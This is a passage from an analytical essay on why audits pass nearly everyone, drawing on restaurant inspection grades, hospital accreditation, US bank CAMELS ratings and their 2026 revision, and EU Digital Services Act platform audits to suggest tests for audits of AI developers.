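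Bunching at the cut-off explains only a small part of San Diego's pass rate, though Ho calls the results grade inflation. About 94% of establishments scored above 90, so they would have earned an A even if every restaurant with exactly 90 points deserved to miss it. The average was 96. Ho accepts that sixty years of grading may have taught restaurants to reach the A standard, which would make San Diego a success. Leniency could explain the scores above 90 only if inspectors were generous all the way up the scale, and a count around the cut-off can't detect that.

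Fear of posting a bad grade doesn't fully explain San Diego's high scores either. Inspectors there also score grocery stores, schools and other premises that never get a letter grade. By subtraction, there were 2,872 of these, and only seven scored below 90. They may be easier to keep clean than restaurants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

New York provides a better test because the stakes there changed during the study, when the city introduced letter grades in July 2010. Inspectors add points for violations, and a score of 13 or lower earns an A.

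| Inspections that ended with | Before letter grades | After letter grades |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points (an A after July 2010) | 1,424 | 3,923 |
| 14 points (a B after July 2010) | 1,784 | 1,416 |

Violations carry fixed numbers of points, which makes some totals naturally more common than others, so the earlier scores are a useful baseline. If the old ratio between the two scores had continued, about 1,550 fewer inspections would have ended at 13. A score of 14 already exposed restaurants to fines before 2010, but missing the cutoff then became more expensive. We would expect these extra scores of 13 if costly grades cause bunching.

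It still doesn't prove that inspectors adjusted the scores, because restaurants could have cleaned up just enough to get an A. But Ho notes that average scores got slightly worse after grading began. The data also have gaps. The city left out restaurants that had closed, and it appears to have overwritten the original scores when restaurants won reductions on appeal, though Ho's main results held up when he checked for this.

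Looking at individual deductions could help separate the inspectors' effect on scores from the restaurants'. If inspectors choose two points over four for the same violation more often when four would take away the restaurant's A, they are probably doing it on purpose. Makofske reports in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* that Los Angeles County had a similar cluster of scores at 90 and responded in 2017 with a new rule for inspections that find several four-point violations.

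This test will be hard to run on AI developers. It needs numerical scores, which auditors may not publish or even calculate, and a dozen developers are too few to show a cluster. An outsider with access to full reports could instead look at how auditors classify individual findings. If auditors often rate shortfalls "almost material" but hardly ever rate them barely material, that is a similar warning.

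### Compare auditors, and follow auditees that switch

The next test is to compare different auditors' ratings. Ho describes a 2009 review in which New York's comptroller looked at 67 restaurant inspectors, each with more than 100 inspections in a year. The average score was 25 points, but some inspectors averaged 15 and others 50. The city was supposed to assign inspectors at random, so they should have seen similar restaurants, and most of the difference probably came from the inspectors.

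AI developers usually choose their own auditors. If one firm passes everybody and another fails a third of its clients, the first may be lenient or may have better clients. An outsider can check which by comparing how the two firms' clients do later. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* makes this comparison for two American hospital accreditors. Of 24 measures of patient outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly between their hospitals. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one false alarm by chance. This suggests that neither accreditor is more lenient than the other, but both could be lenient.

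Comparing two inspections of the same auditee shows whether the scores measure anything lasting. A restaurant's earlier score explains about a quarter of the variation in its next one in San Diego, but less than 2% in New York. A New York restaurant that scored in the A range at one initial inspection had a 37% chance of scoring in that range at the next, compared with 20% for a restaurant that had scored in the C range.

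So San Diego's grades were saturated even though the underlying scores contained information, while New York's grades were well spread out but predicted little. A regulator trying to fix a saturated scale therefore shouldn't assume it has succeeded when auditors give more Bs. Agreement between inspections doesn't prove quality either, because inspectors in both cities seem to have had access to earlier results and may have copied their predecessors' judgments.

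You can learn more from changes of auditor, because the company being audited stays the same. X, for example, changed its auditor under the EU's platform law. If developers are shopping for lenient auditors, those with bad ratings should switch more often, and their ratings should then rise more than those of developers that had equally bad ratings but kept their auditor.

The comparison with developers that stayed is essential because a bad rating is often partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be better anyway. New York's health department boasted that 38% of restaurants with 14 to 27 points got an A when a new inspector returned, but 39% of all restaurants got an A at their initial inspection. As Ho points out, the department would have seen the same improvement if every score were random.

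### Inspect again, or plant faults

The tests so far use existing records. They can show that something is odd about the ratings, but not how many deficient auditees pass. Measuring that requires back-checks.

The second inspector should choose a random sample of audited developers, including some that failed, and shouldn't know the first result. If she finds a serious deficiency in a developer that passed, she can then read the first auditor's report. If the report doesn't mention the deficiency, the auditor missed it or left it out. If the report lists it as a minor finding, the standard was low or the auditor was lenient.

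A developer that was sound on the day of the audit may have slipped by the time of a back-check. One back-check within days of the audit and another, unannounced, six months later can distinguish an auditor who missed a fault from a developer that fixed its faults only for the visit. A later section describes an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in which economists used back-checks.

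A back-check may miss the same faults as the first audit if the second inspector uses the same checklist and asks the same people. Planting faults avoids this problem, because the regulator knows in advance what the auditor should find. With the developer's agreement, a regulator could remove the minutes of one safety meeting from the records, or set up a test model with a known dangerous behaviour, and see whether the auditor notices.

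Planting faults measures the detection rate directly, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If the auditor finds four out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 12% to 74%. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than real ones, and an auditor who knows about the programme may search more carefully than usual. Because planted faults need to be harmless, they provide the least evidence about how well the auditor detects the most serious dangers.

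### Check ratings against later failures

The most direct test is to check whether auditees with good ratings have fewer failures later. It is also the slowest, because it requires waiting for failures to happen.

American hospitals are a good subject because thousands of them treat similar patients. Most pay a private body to accredit them, and states inspect the rest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones. It used the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over who were admitted for 15 medical conditions or six kinds of surgery.

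| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The death rates come from Healthcare Dive's summary and the readmission rates from Crist's report in Physician's Weekly. Crist adds that patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected hospitals, and that it made no difference which private body had accredited a hospital.

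Accredited hospitals thus had about four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, and even that small advantage may not be due to accreditation. Ashish Jha, a co-author, told the Wall Street Journal that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to choose the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor (reported in Advisory Board, 2018). He expected them to have better outcomes and was worried that the effect was so small.

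But the study doesn't compare hospitals that passed with hospitals that failed. Both groups had been through an inspection, so similar death rates may mean that accreditation and state inspection are equally good or equally useless. Hospitals can learn from the study whether private accreditation is worth paying for, but it doesn't show patients how much a pass lowers the chance that a hospital is dangerous.

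Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, objects that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation aims to improve, which is a fair point. He also says that of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 135 favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. This count is less persuasive than it looks, because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, and a small, weak study counts for as much as one with four million patients.

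The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* is more useful here because some of the studies it covers measure how well hospitals complied with accreditation standards. Several found significantly lower death rates in hospitals that complied well than in those that complied poorly, although others found no such difference. If the studies that found a difference are right, the details of an accreditation report can predict death rates even when accreditation itself predicts little.

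An outcome test of AI audits will have far less data. Lam and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of deaths to count, whereas there are few AI developers and catastrophic failures of their systems are rare. If 19 developers pass and one fails, whatever happens to that one could easily be luck. A regulator could instead count near misses, security breaches and late corrections to safety reports, which are more common. But careful developers may report more of them, which would make good practice look like failure. The regulator would first need to make reporting compulsory, or find incidents in a way that doesn't depend on developers' candour.

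### Which test to use

An outsider with little money should start with published scores and findings, then use back-checks to settle what they leave open.

| Explanation | Trace in the data | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Auditees really are good | High pass rate from the first round; few later failures | Back-checks of a random sample; later failures |
| Auditees repaired faults before the audit | Fewer findings each round; outside measures of quality improve, and fade later if the repairs were for show | Back-checks soon after the audit and again months later |
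| Only strong auditees volunteered | Pass rate falls when audits become compulsory; those who stay out differ from those who join | Compare volunteers with the rest; audit some of the rest |
| The bar is low, or the auditee wrote it | Serious findings beside clean conclusions; pass rate jumps when the cut-off moves | Apply a stricter standard to the same evidence |
| The auditor is lenient, or the auditee shopped for her | Pass rates differ between auditors with similar clients; ratings rise after a switch | Compare auditors; follow switchers and non-switchers with equal ratings; planted faults |
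| A failing grade costs too much | Scores bunch just inside the cut-off, more so when the stakes rise | Bunching test before and after a change in the stakes |

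## What happens to bank supervisory ratings when most banks pass and the scale changes

Most ways of testing why nearly everyone passes require many ratings and a record of later failures. American bank supervision has both, and regulators have recently changed two of its rating scales. The comparison with AI developers is limited, because bank examiners are usually public officials whom the bank doesn't choose. Examiners can also measure a bank's capital in dollars, but there is no agreed measure of how safely an AI developer works.

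### The CAMELS scale and the line between 2 and 3

Examiners give every American bank, savings association and credit union a CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk (how much it would lose if, say, interest rates rose). Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the whole institution a composite grade on the same scale. They can give some components more weight than others, so the composite isn't a simple average.

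More than 8,500 institutions have supervisory ratings, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The ratings are highly confidential, so a bank's directors and senior managers learn its grades but its depositors and investors don't.

A bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 is basically sound. At 3, examiners have some concerns but think failure is unlikely. At 4, failure is a distinct possibility, and at 5 it is highly probable.

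The most important line is between 2 and 3. Under federal law, a bank generally needs a 2 or better on both its composite and management ratings to count as "well managed". This status lets it expand in some ways without asking regulators first (Federal Register, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS reform arrives federal regulators propose sweeping supervisory changes* (2026) adds that ratings can affect merger approvals, new branches and the risk of enforcement action. So for many purposes the five grades work as a pass/fail rating.

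Most banks pass. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) publishes the number of "problem banks", those with a composite rating of 4 or 5, every quarter, but it doesn't publish individual ratings. Outside a crisis, problem banks usually make up only 1% to 2% of all banks.

### What a rating adds to public data

If anyone could work out a bank's rating from its published accounts, there would be little reason to send examiners. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) test how predictable ratings are, using 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. The Federal Reserve assigns all of these companies' ratings, which are separate from CAMELS but use the same 1-to-5 scale.

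The researchers predict each rating from the company's previous rating and five figures from its accounts, such as its size and its ratio of equity to assets. This model explains 72.5% of the variation in ratings. Adding more data helps only a little. For publicly traded companies, going from six inputs to 34 raises the share explained from 67.6% to 71.0%.

An outsider might not be able to predict ratings this well, because the previous rating is confidential. It is probably the most useful input, since a bank's rating tends to stay the same from one year to the next.

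Beyhaghi and colleagues then round each prediction to a whole grade and compare it with the grade the examiner gave. The average gap, ignoring direction, is 0.219 grades. Because every gap is a whole number of grades, at least 78% of the ratings must match the prediction exactly.

The rest might reflect what the examiner found out, or just her personal standards. The gaps are larger when examiners have better access to private information. They are larger by about 12% of the average gap when the examination takes place on site, and about 15% smaller when the examiner's office is more than 50 miles away. They are also about 20% smaller for listed companies, which the public already knows more about.

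This suggests examiners do learn something from their visits, but a rating further from the prediction isn't necessarily more accurate. An examiner who works near a bank may know its loans better, but she may also give its managers the benefit of the doubt because she knows them.

The banks' later results are more informative. After an examiner is unexpectedly lenient, the share of the bank's loans that borrowers have stopped repaying rises by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3%. When a rating is one grade tougher than predicted, the bank's assets fall by 5.9%, its lending falls by 2.1 percentage points and its capital ratios rise by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

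Banks' response to tough ratings shows that they take them seriously, but the ratings could still be wrong. A bank that faces limits on its growth will probably shrink even if the examiner misjudged it.

### Tough examiners and lenient years

Some examiners are consistently tougher than others. Beyhaghi and colleagues measure how far an examiner's ratings of other banks depart from the predicted ratings, and use that to predict her rating of the bank in question. If she has rated other banks one full grade more harshly than predicted, she will rate this one about a quarter of a grade more harshly. An examiner who has been half a grade tougher will therefore give roughly one extra downgrade in every eight examinations.

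Regulators don't seem to send tougher examiners to weaker banks. An examiner's toughness doesn't predict the rating a bank had before she arrived, which is what we would expect if regulators assign examiners mainly by who is available.

Rating standards also change over time. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the average rating was up to 0.28 grades more lenient than the model predicted. By 2014, after Congress had passed stricter banking laws, ratings were 0.08 grades tougher than predicted. They were lenient again in the years before several banks failed in 2023.

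Some of this shift may come from the model, which assumes that banks with the same accounts should get the same rating in a boom as in a crisis. But if the shift is real, a 2 given in 2014 is better evidence of a sound bank than a 2 given in 2008.

### Late downgrades before the failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because it had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 2% interest and new bonds then start to pay 5%, the old bond will sell for only about $77. The bank can wait ten years and get its $100 back, but only if its depositors don't want their money sooner. Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

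Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, check whether examiners saw this risk at American banks generally. They sort banks into five equal groups by how long their assets will take to mature, and count how often examiners lowered the grade for sensitivity to market risk.

| Banks whose market-risk grade fell | Before interest rates began to rise | After |
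|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 6% | 8% |
| Most exposed fifth | 6% | 16% |

Examiners evidently understood the risk, because they downgraded exposed banks about twice as often as other banks. But they started only in the second quarter of 2022, after the Federal Reserve had begun to raise rates. By then banks' accounts already showed the losses. In the first quarter of 2022, the median bank had unrealised losses of about 1% of its total assets, and one bank in 20 had losses of more than 3%.

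The examination schedule doesn't explain the delay. Examiners visit only about 15% of banks in a given quarter, so some banks wait a long time for a new rating. But the table covers only banks that examiners had just visited, and before the second quarter of 2022 examiners rated the exposed banks no more harshly than the others.

Even after the downgrades began, a bank that kept its grade wasn't much safer than one picked at random. Of the most exposed banks, 84% kept their grade, compared with 92% of the least exposed. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.91, so learning that a bank had kept its grade should have lowered the odds that it belonged to the most exposed group, rather than the least exposed, by only 9%. Before the second quarter, the ratio was 1. (The figures cover changes in grades, so they leave out any exposed banks that already had a poor one.)

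Examiners also paid attention to how banks labelled their bonds. A bank that says it will hold a bond until it matures can leave any loss in the bond's value off its balance sheet and mention it only in the notes to its accounts. Examiners began to downgrade banks for losses on other bonds in the second quarter of 2022, but didn't do so significantly for losses on bonds labelled as held to maturity until the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. They also weren't significantly more likely to downgrade banks that relied on uninsured deposits, although some of these estimates are imprecise.

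Gopalan and Granja find no significant link between a bank's exposure to rising interest rates and a downgrade of its composite rating, even after the second quarter of 2022. Anyone who saw only the composite would have missed the warning in the component grades. Merging grades similarly hides differences between auditees that pass.

Earlier downgrades might not have helped much. Downgraded banks did sell some of their long-term bonds, but Gopalan and Granja estimate that starting the downgrades two quarters sooner would have reduced losses by $9.44 billion, only about 1% of those banks' capital.

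Silicon Valley Bank shows that supervisors can find problems at a bank long before they lower its ratings. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, described the sequence to Congress in March 2023. Near the end of 2021, supervisors issued six findings about the bank's liquidity management. In May 2022 they issued three more, about its board, risk management and internal audit. They did not lower its management grade to 3 until that summer, and they delivered a finding on interest-rate risk in November. The Federal Reserve's later review of the failure reports that supervisors were also planning to lower the market-risk grade, but the bank collapsed first. By then it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

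So the supervisors knew a good deal about the bank's weaknesses. They included more of what they knew in their findings than in their ratings, but the public saw neither the findings nor the ratings.

### Random checks on banks' own grades

Banks also grade their own loans, and they have a reason to be generous, because a poor grade may require them to set money aside for losses, which reduces their profits. Under the Shared National Credit Program, federal examiners check the grades on large loans that several institutions share.

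In *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage*, Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025) use the programme's records to look for inflated grades on a five-step scale from "pass" to "loss". A loan's grade falls by about 0.07 steps a year on average. The researchers argue that if the first grades had been fair, upgrades and downgrades would balance out in the long run, so a steady decline means that the first grades were too high.

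I don't think the decline proves this. A loan that starts with the top grade can only stay there or fall, so even honestly assigned grades would slip somewhat.

Gaul and colleagues also find that loans with higher interest rates are downgraded faster, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier when they set the rates but didn't reflect this in the grades. This evidence is more convincing, but "pass" is a broad category, and an honest banker could give that grade to both a very safe loan and a fairly safe one.

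Their best evidence comes from how the programme chose loans between 2007 and 2015. Examiners had to check certain loans and picked others at random, at rates that depended on factors such as a loan's size and previous grade. Banks had to submit their own grades before they knew which loans the examiners would pick. The researchers could therefore compare the bank's grade with the examiners' grade for the same loan, and examined loans with similar ones that the examiners didn't pick. They estimate that examinations made the grades 41.8% more timely, through downgrades.

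When examiners checked more loans in one industry, banks later also revised their grades for loans in that industry that nobody had examined. The share of loans that examiners downgraded had no such effect, so the researchers conclude that banks were learning from the examinations rather than reacting to the downgrades.

This design could work even with only a dozen AI developers, because each has many separate safety commitments. A regulator could ask a developer to grade itself on every commitment, then send an auditor to check a random selection. The design would work less well for commitments that apply only in rare emergencies, since there may be nothing to check yet.

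### Community Reinvestment Act ratings

Public ratings under the Community Reinvestment Act suggest that secrecy is not why bank ratings cluster near the top. The 1977 law requires regulators to assess how well banks serve the credit needs of their communities, including poorer neighbourhoods. Regulators publish a written evaluation and a grade of Outstanding, Satisfactory, Needs to Improve or Substantial Noncompliance.

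For decades, well over 90% of banks have received one of the top two grades, usually Satisfactory, so a public rating can be as concentrated in the top grades as a confidential one.

Perhaps most banks pass because they have had almost fifty years to learn what examiners want, and because regulators can take a poor rating into account when a bank asks to merge. The standard may also be easy to meet. Lending data that the examiners didn't use could help show which explanations are right.

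Publication helps people who read more than the rating. A community group can read a bank's evaluation to judge whether the bank lends in the group's neighbourhood, which it can't do with a CAMELS rating. The group can also tell an Outstanding bank from a Satisfactory one, although this won't help it choose among the many Satisfactory banks.

The standard may soon change, because two of the federal regulators have proposed targeted amendments to the rules (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*).

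### A scale that most large firms failed

Since 2019, the Federal Reserve has used a different rating system for holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It grades each company's capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, but doesn't combine the grades into a composite. The four possible grades are Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1 and Deficient-2. Under the original rule, a company with any deficient grade did not count as well managed.

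Michelle Bowman, the current head of supervision, said in a June 2025 speech that about two-thirds of large firms were rated unsatisfactory on this scale in the first half of 2024. She found this odd because the vast majority of them met all expectations for capital and liquidity. Most of the failing firms therefore fell short on governance and controls.

In November 2025, the Federal Reserve changed the definition of "well managed" to allow a firm one Deficient-1 grade if its other two grades are better. A single Deficient-2 still disqualifies a firm.

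Of the 64 possible combinations of the three grades, eight qualified as well managed under the old rule and 20 do under the new one. The combinations aren't equally common, so these counts don't show how much the pass rate will rise. The firms that gain are those with exactly one moderate deficiency, which now pass without having to fix anything. Bowman's figures suggest that many firms were in that position.

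Supporters of the change argue that the old rule was misleading because it put firms with plenty of capital and cash in the same category as firms short of both. Barr, who remained a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the change. Critics like him argue that a firm with a serious known deficiency isn't well managed in any ordinary sense, and that the old rule gave it a strong reason to fix the problem.

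Silicon Valley Bank's parent company is a difficult example for the supporters. In the summer of 2022, supervisors rated its governance and controls Deficient-1. Under the new definition, the parent would not have lost its well-managed status because of that grade alone, although the bank's own management grade of 3 would still have counted against the parent.

Both sides could be partly right. New York's restaurant grades were also well spread out, yet they predicted little. The important question is whether firms with poor governance grades later lose more than other firms with similar capital and liquidity. With only a few dozen large firms, that could take many years to establish.

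### The 2026 revision of CAMELS

The CAMELS system is now changing in a similar way. In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which includes the federal bank regulators, proposed the first major revision since 1996. The proposal mainly aims to tie ratings more closely to "material financial risk". The table summarises the proposal in the Federal Register.

| | Existing system | May 2026 proposal |
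|---|---|---|
| Weight of management in the composite | Examiners give it "special consideration" | No special consideration |
| Management grade of 3 or worse | Weak risk management can be enough | Generally requires material financial risk, unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or a significant breach of the law |
| How the bank responds to auditors and supervisors | Counts towards the management grade | No longer on the list of factors |
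| Findings from specialist reviews, such as those of computer systems | Often lower the management grade | Count only if they affect the bank's overall condition, pose material financial risk or involve significant breaches of the law |
| Factors that aren't on the list | Examiners may consider them | Only in exceptional cases or when business practices change, with a written explanation |

The FFIEC (2026) announced final revisions to CAMELS on 4 December 2026. They keep its basic structure and the focus on material risks. The council can only recommend the revisions, so each regulator has to adopt them separately. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects to issue its own proposal shortly. Its examiners will use the existing system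 until it adopts a new one.

Suppose a bank has strong profits and plenty of capital, but its board keeps ignoring examiners' warnings about poor records. Under the existing system, an examiner could give it a 3 for management, and it would lose its well-managed status. Under the proposal, the examiner would generally have to give the same bank a better rating, a 2, unless the poor records led to a material financial risk or met one of the other conditions.

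This looks like grade inflation, but the agencies would reply that they have changed what the rating measures. Either way, higher ratings on the new scale than on the old one don't show that banks have improved.

### Was management overrated?

Bankers have long complained that examiners put too much weight on management. American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul* quotes a supporter of the changes who thinks management has had "undue weight". Management is also the hardest component to measure. Bank Director's *Examiners will dial back on management in ratings revamp* says it includes board oversight, pay policies and the adequacy of audits, and reasonable examiners could easily disagree about any of these. Beyhaghi and colleagues found lasting differences between examiners, which gives the complaint some support, although their study covers overall ratings rather than management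 grades.

If an examiner lowers a bank's rating over paperwork that poses no real danger, the bank may also lend less for no good reason. In a May 2026 OCC statement, Comptroller Jonathan Gould welcomed a move away from "process-heavy oversight". FFIEC Chair Bowman promised more "quantitative factors" and predictability, according to NCUA's *Agencies request comment financial institutions rating system*.

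The agencies checked the claim about weight by analysing ratings from 2000 to 2025. Their analysis suggests that management had the most influence on the composite, particularly in recent years. We would expect this because the existing rules told examiners to give management special consideration, so it doesn't show that management had too much influence. For that, the agencies would need evidence that a composite with less weight on management predicts failures better, and their proposal doesn't provide any.

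Relying more on financial measures also means that a rating adds less to a bank's published accounts, where anyone can already read its capital and earnings. Only an examiner can find out whether the bank's board listens to bad news. In the Federal Register, the agencies cite research finding that existing ratings have predicted failure better than balance sheets alone. They concede that the revision could "diminish the information content of ratings", though they consider this unlikely.

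Both sides can cite the late downgrades of 2022. Supporters can argue that examiners should have spent less time on process and more on bonds, which were a material financial risk by any definition. Opponents can reply that examiners at Silicon Valley Bank lowered the management grade before the market-risk grade, so regulators are reducing the weight of the component that gave the earlier warning. One bank is too little evidence to settle the argument, especially since examiners who lower the management grade at many banks will sometimes, by chance, lower it at one that is about to fail.

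Much will depend on how examiners interpret "material financial risk". Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the term was legally ambiguous. For example, a bank in 2021 might have had a large stock of long-term bonds and no plan for higher interest rates, but hardly any losses yet. One examiner might call this a material risk, while another might wait for the losses, repeating the delay of 2022.

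The problem would be worse for AI developers. A bank's losses usually build up in its accounts before it fails, but a developer with careless safety procedures may cause no measurable harm until something goes badly wrong. If auditors could mark down only weaknesses that had already created a demonstrable risk, they would pass almost every developer.

### What the public and the supervisors lose

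The public has never seen individual CAMELS ratings, but the statistics it does see may become less informative. Under the proposal, a composite of 4 would require deficient financial performance. Weak risk management alone would not be enough unless it led to visible deterioration or material financial risk. The FDIC's count of problem banks could therefore fall even if no bank improved. Outsiders can sometimes infer from a large firm's acquisitions that it has well-managed status, but that status is also weaker evidence than it was before November 2025.

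Supervisors lose less, because they still have the examiners' reports. But they can no longer use the grades to quickly find banks with weak management, since more of those banks will have the same grade as well-run ones. They also can't directly compare a bank's grades from before and after the change, though grading a sample of banks under both systems for a year or two could partly solve this.

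The confidential findings could still contain the details, but regulators are changing those findings too. The most important are "matters requiring attention", which a bank has to correct. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since November 2026, that limits these matters to violations of banking law and conduct that could cause material financial harm. According to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026), the rule defines financial harm in terms of every CAMELS component except management.

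Examiners can still record a smaller weakness as a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to correct it, and nobody has to show it to the board, so the directors may never hear about it.

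## What the first rounds of platform audits under EU law show

Audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are a closer guide than bank supervision to what AI developers can expect, because the platforms choose and pay their own auditors and have to publish the reports. Banks don't choose their examiners, and their CAMELS ratings are confidential.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online services generally, but those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, including hiring an independent auditor every year under Article 37. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for the largest services, designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's audits will cover its duties under the DSA, but not whether OpenAI follows its safety framework.

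The auditor checks dozens of obligations, from publishing terms and conditions in every EU language to protecting children. She gives one of four results for each, which KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) defines roughly as follows:

- positive: the service complied;
- positive with comments: it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements;
- negative: it didn't comply;
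- disclaimer of opinion: the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to decide.

The auditor normally also gives an overall opinion on the service. If an opinion isn't positive, she has to recommend fixes, and the company publishes a response.

### Most opinions are positive, but most services fail

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) has the most complete tally. It covers 19 services in the first round, published in late 2024, and 23 in the second, published a year later. Two more services, Temu and XNXX, had not published second-round reports by December 2025.

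As Albert points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, KPMG, EY and Deloitte together carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's count therefore includes its own opinions, and its headline finding of "steady improvement" suits a firm that sells these audits. But the reports are public, so anyone willing to read them can check the count.

| | First round | Second round |
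|---|---|---|
| **Opinions on single obligations** | | |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| **Overall opinions on services** | | |
| Positive | 0 of 19 | 1 of 23 |
| Positive with comments | 1 of 19 | 1 of 23 |
| Negative | 16 of 19 | 19 of 23 |
| No overall opinion | 2 of 19 | 2 of 23 |

In the second round, 94% of opinions on individual obligations were passes, counting "positive with comments" as a pass. Yet 19 of the 21 services that received an overall opinion failed, so results were nearly uniform at both levels, but in opposite directions.

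One negative opinion on an obligation is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative. In the second round, no service with a negative opinion on any obligation got a positive overall opinion. Suppose a service has 50 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion. It would have a 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, chance of avoiding them all, so roughly 95% of such services would fail overall. For half of them to pass, the chance of a negative opinion on each obligation would have to drop to about 1.4%.

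Among services with at least one negative opinion, the share of obligations with a negative opinion ranged from about 1% to 23%. Readers couldn't tell a careful platform from a careless one using only the overall opinions or only the averages. The overall opinions alone would suggest that hardly any platform obeys the law, and the averages alone would suggest that nearly all of them do.

KPMG's figure of 84% negative for the first round represents 16 of 19 services. But Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who all work for KPMG, write in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, which makes 18 of 19. These figures can both be right because 16 services had a negative overall opinion, and two more had negative opinions on some obligations but no overall opinion. However, KPMG counts two overall disclaimers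 in one place and names three services (AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram) in another. It describes some of these as "negative" disclaimers, so it may have counted one of the three as a negative opinion.

### Why the share of negative opinions almost halved

The entropy of a set of ratings, as explained earlier, is the most information that they can carry. For the first round's opinions on single obligations, it is:

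−(0.72 × log₂ 0.72 + 0.17 × log₂ 0.17 + 0.11 × log₂ 0.11) = 0.341 + 0.435 + 0.350 = 1.13 bits

The ceiling calculated from the second round's shares is 0.92 bits, 18% lower than in the first round. Much of the 0.92 bits depends on the comments, because the ceiling would have been 0.33 bits if the auditors had reported only pass or fail.

An overall opinion can carry at most 0.55 bits of information about a service, excluding the two services that didn't get one. Fifty opinions on single obligations could in theory carry up to 46 bits, although the real figure would be lower because a service that fails one obligation is probably more likely to fail others.

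The fall in entropy from 1.13 to 0.92 bits doesn't show whether platforms complied better or auditors became more lenient. Entropy depends only on the share of opinions in each grade, and those shares would change in the same way if platforms fixed half of their failures or if auditors overlooked half of them.

The results for particular obligations are more helpful. These are some of the largest changes that KPMG reports:

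| Obligation | Negative in first round | Negative in second round |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid manipulative page design | 26% | 5% |
| Give users reasons for removing or restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Explain how feeds rank content, and let users change this | 13–25% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report of illegal content, and how to appeal | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with official recognition | 0% | 23% |

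Negative opinions almost tripled on one obligation, which counts against auditors having become more lenient across the board. If they had, we would expect negative opinions to fall on most obligations. But auditors could still have become more lenient on some obligations and stricter on others, or had more to test in the second year. KPMG also warns that there is little evidence so far that platforms' quick fixes to their reporting systems will last.

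The mix of services changed too, because four of the 23 were being audited for the first time. A fair comparison would include only the 19 services audited in both rounds.

Disclaimers could also account for part of the fall. The three shares add up to 100% in each round, so they seem to leave disclaimers out. Suppose auditors give 100 opinions, 11 of them negative, and a year later withhold an opinion in five of those 11 cases. The share of negative opinions drops from 11% to 6 out of 95, or 6.3%, even though no platform has fixed anything. Something like this happened at X, though the table shows that it didn't happen across the whole regime.

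### Opinions withheld during investigations

In the first round, nine of the 19 services had more than one disclaimer. Some disclaimers had mundane causes. Platforms have to cooperate with outside bodies that settle disputes with users, but the Commission hadn't yet published its list of these bodies, so the auditor of Zalando, an online fashion shop, issued a disclaimer. According to KPMG, auditors of other services either treated similar obligations as out of scope or gave a positive opinion. Similar situations therefore led to three different results, only one of which counts as a pass.

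Disclaimers are more controversial when the Commission is already investigating a service. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors in many such cases not to reach a conclusion on the obligation under investigation. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook and KPMG skipped six at TikTok.

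They included the main duties under Articles 34 and 35, which require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children, public health or civic debate. These articles are the part of the DSA most similar to an AI developer's safety framework.

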